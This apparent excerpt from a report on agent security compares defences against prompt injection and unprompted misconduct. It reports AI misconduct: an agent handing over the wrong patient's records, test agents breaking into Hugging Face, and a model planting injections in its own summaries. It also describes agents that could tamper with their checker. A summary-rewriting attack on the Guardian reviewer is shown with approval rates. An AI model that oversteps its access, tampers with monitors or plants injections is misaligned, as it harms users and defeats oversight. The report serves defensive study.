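The gate protects what the user has stated. If the user writes "make the change the notice asks for", the request contains no account number, and the system is again limited in how well it can tell a genuine notice from a forged one. The company would then have to authenticate the notice, for example with a digital signature from the landlord.

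### When no one is attacking

An agent may also take an unauthorised action even when it has read no hostile text. Summers and colleagues describe a test in which a user asks for Joyce's medical records and the agent, unable to find them, returns Jake's. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, an incident that Summers and colleagues cite as an example of a prohibited action.

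Whether a protection still works in such cases depends on whether it trusts the model:

| Protection | What it relies on | If the model misbehaves unprompted |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox or network allowlist | The software that enforces it | The limit still holds |
| Command gate with rules that people wrote | The gate and the rules | The gate still blocks forbidden calls |
| CaMeL's checks on who may read data | The interpreter, labels and policies | Forbidden disclosures stay blocked |
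| SPA's integrity labels | The planner as well | Values the planner invents count as trusted |
| Progent's generated policy | The model that writes it | The policy may permit the harmful call |
| Dongol's fence theorem | The fixed plan | The theorem doesn't cover a harmful plan |

If SPA's planner writes a wrong bank account into a plan, the account counts as trusted, as it would in CaMeL, because it gets the same label as the user's request. Girrens and Wang exclude such failures from their threat model. A rule that permits payments only to approved accounts would stop this failure, because it applies regardless of why the planner chose the account.

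Fei and colleagues assume an honest summariser, but they also cite an OpenAI report of a model that wrote prompt injections into its own summaries during training. Their gate would keep such text from the policy writer, but the policy writer is itself a model and could still grant too much.

A checker that runs outside the model must also be protected from the agent. An agent with an unrestricted shell might edit the checker's rules or read its cryptographic keys, even if no attacker is involved. Fei and colleagues therefore recommend isolating their gate from any agent that runs code on the same machine, for example with a sandbox. This is Anderson's old requirement that a reference monitor be tamperproof, which is harder to meet when agents have general-purpose tools.

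### What developers use now

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* describes a combination of fixed limits and learned defences that developers use for browsing, programming and other agents:

- Sandboxes restrict which files an agent can open and which servers it can contact.
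- Users can grant a tool access to sensitive information for one occasion only.
- A "logged out" mode lets an agent act without the user's credentials.
- Some agents won't automatically open a web address that isn't already publicly indexed.
- Directories of vetted tools reduce the chance that an agent connects to a malicious one.
- Classifiers look for attacks, and the agent asks for confirmation before serious or irreversible actions.

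The logged-out mode suits open-ended browsing particularly well. A hostile page can determine the agent's next step, but the agent can't access the user's accounts or complete a purchase that requires the user to log in.

Some companies have added to these basic limits. Anthropic added auto mode to Claude Code, and Microsoft added experimental labels to GitHub Copilot CLI. OpenAI's Codex has a reviewer called Guardian that checks consequential calls against what the user authorised. The Forum presents Google DeepMind's CaMeL as a design pattern but names no product that uses it.

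In October 2026 OpenAI changed Guardian to treat compaction summaries as the assistant's words. Fei and colleagues tested the change by rewriting a summary to say the user wanted a payment sent to the attacker. The earlier version approved the payment in 5 of 33 cases and the later one in none. When the summary was unaltered and the user had told the agent to follow a landlord's notice, both versions still approved 2 of 33 payments to the attacker. They approved none of 18 when the user hadn't delegated the decision.

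The Forum expects fixed limits alone to reduce usefulness too much, and warns against relying on detection alone. It lists poisoned memory, compromised tools and actions the user didn't intend among the remaining risks, and also raises the problem of approval fatigue. Permissions that expire after each task would reduce the damage from all of these, but they are poorly suited to recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar every day from new emails.
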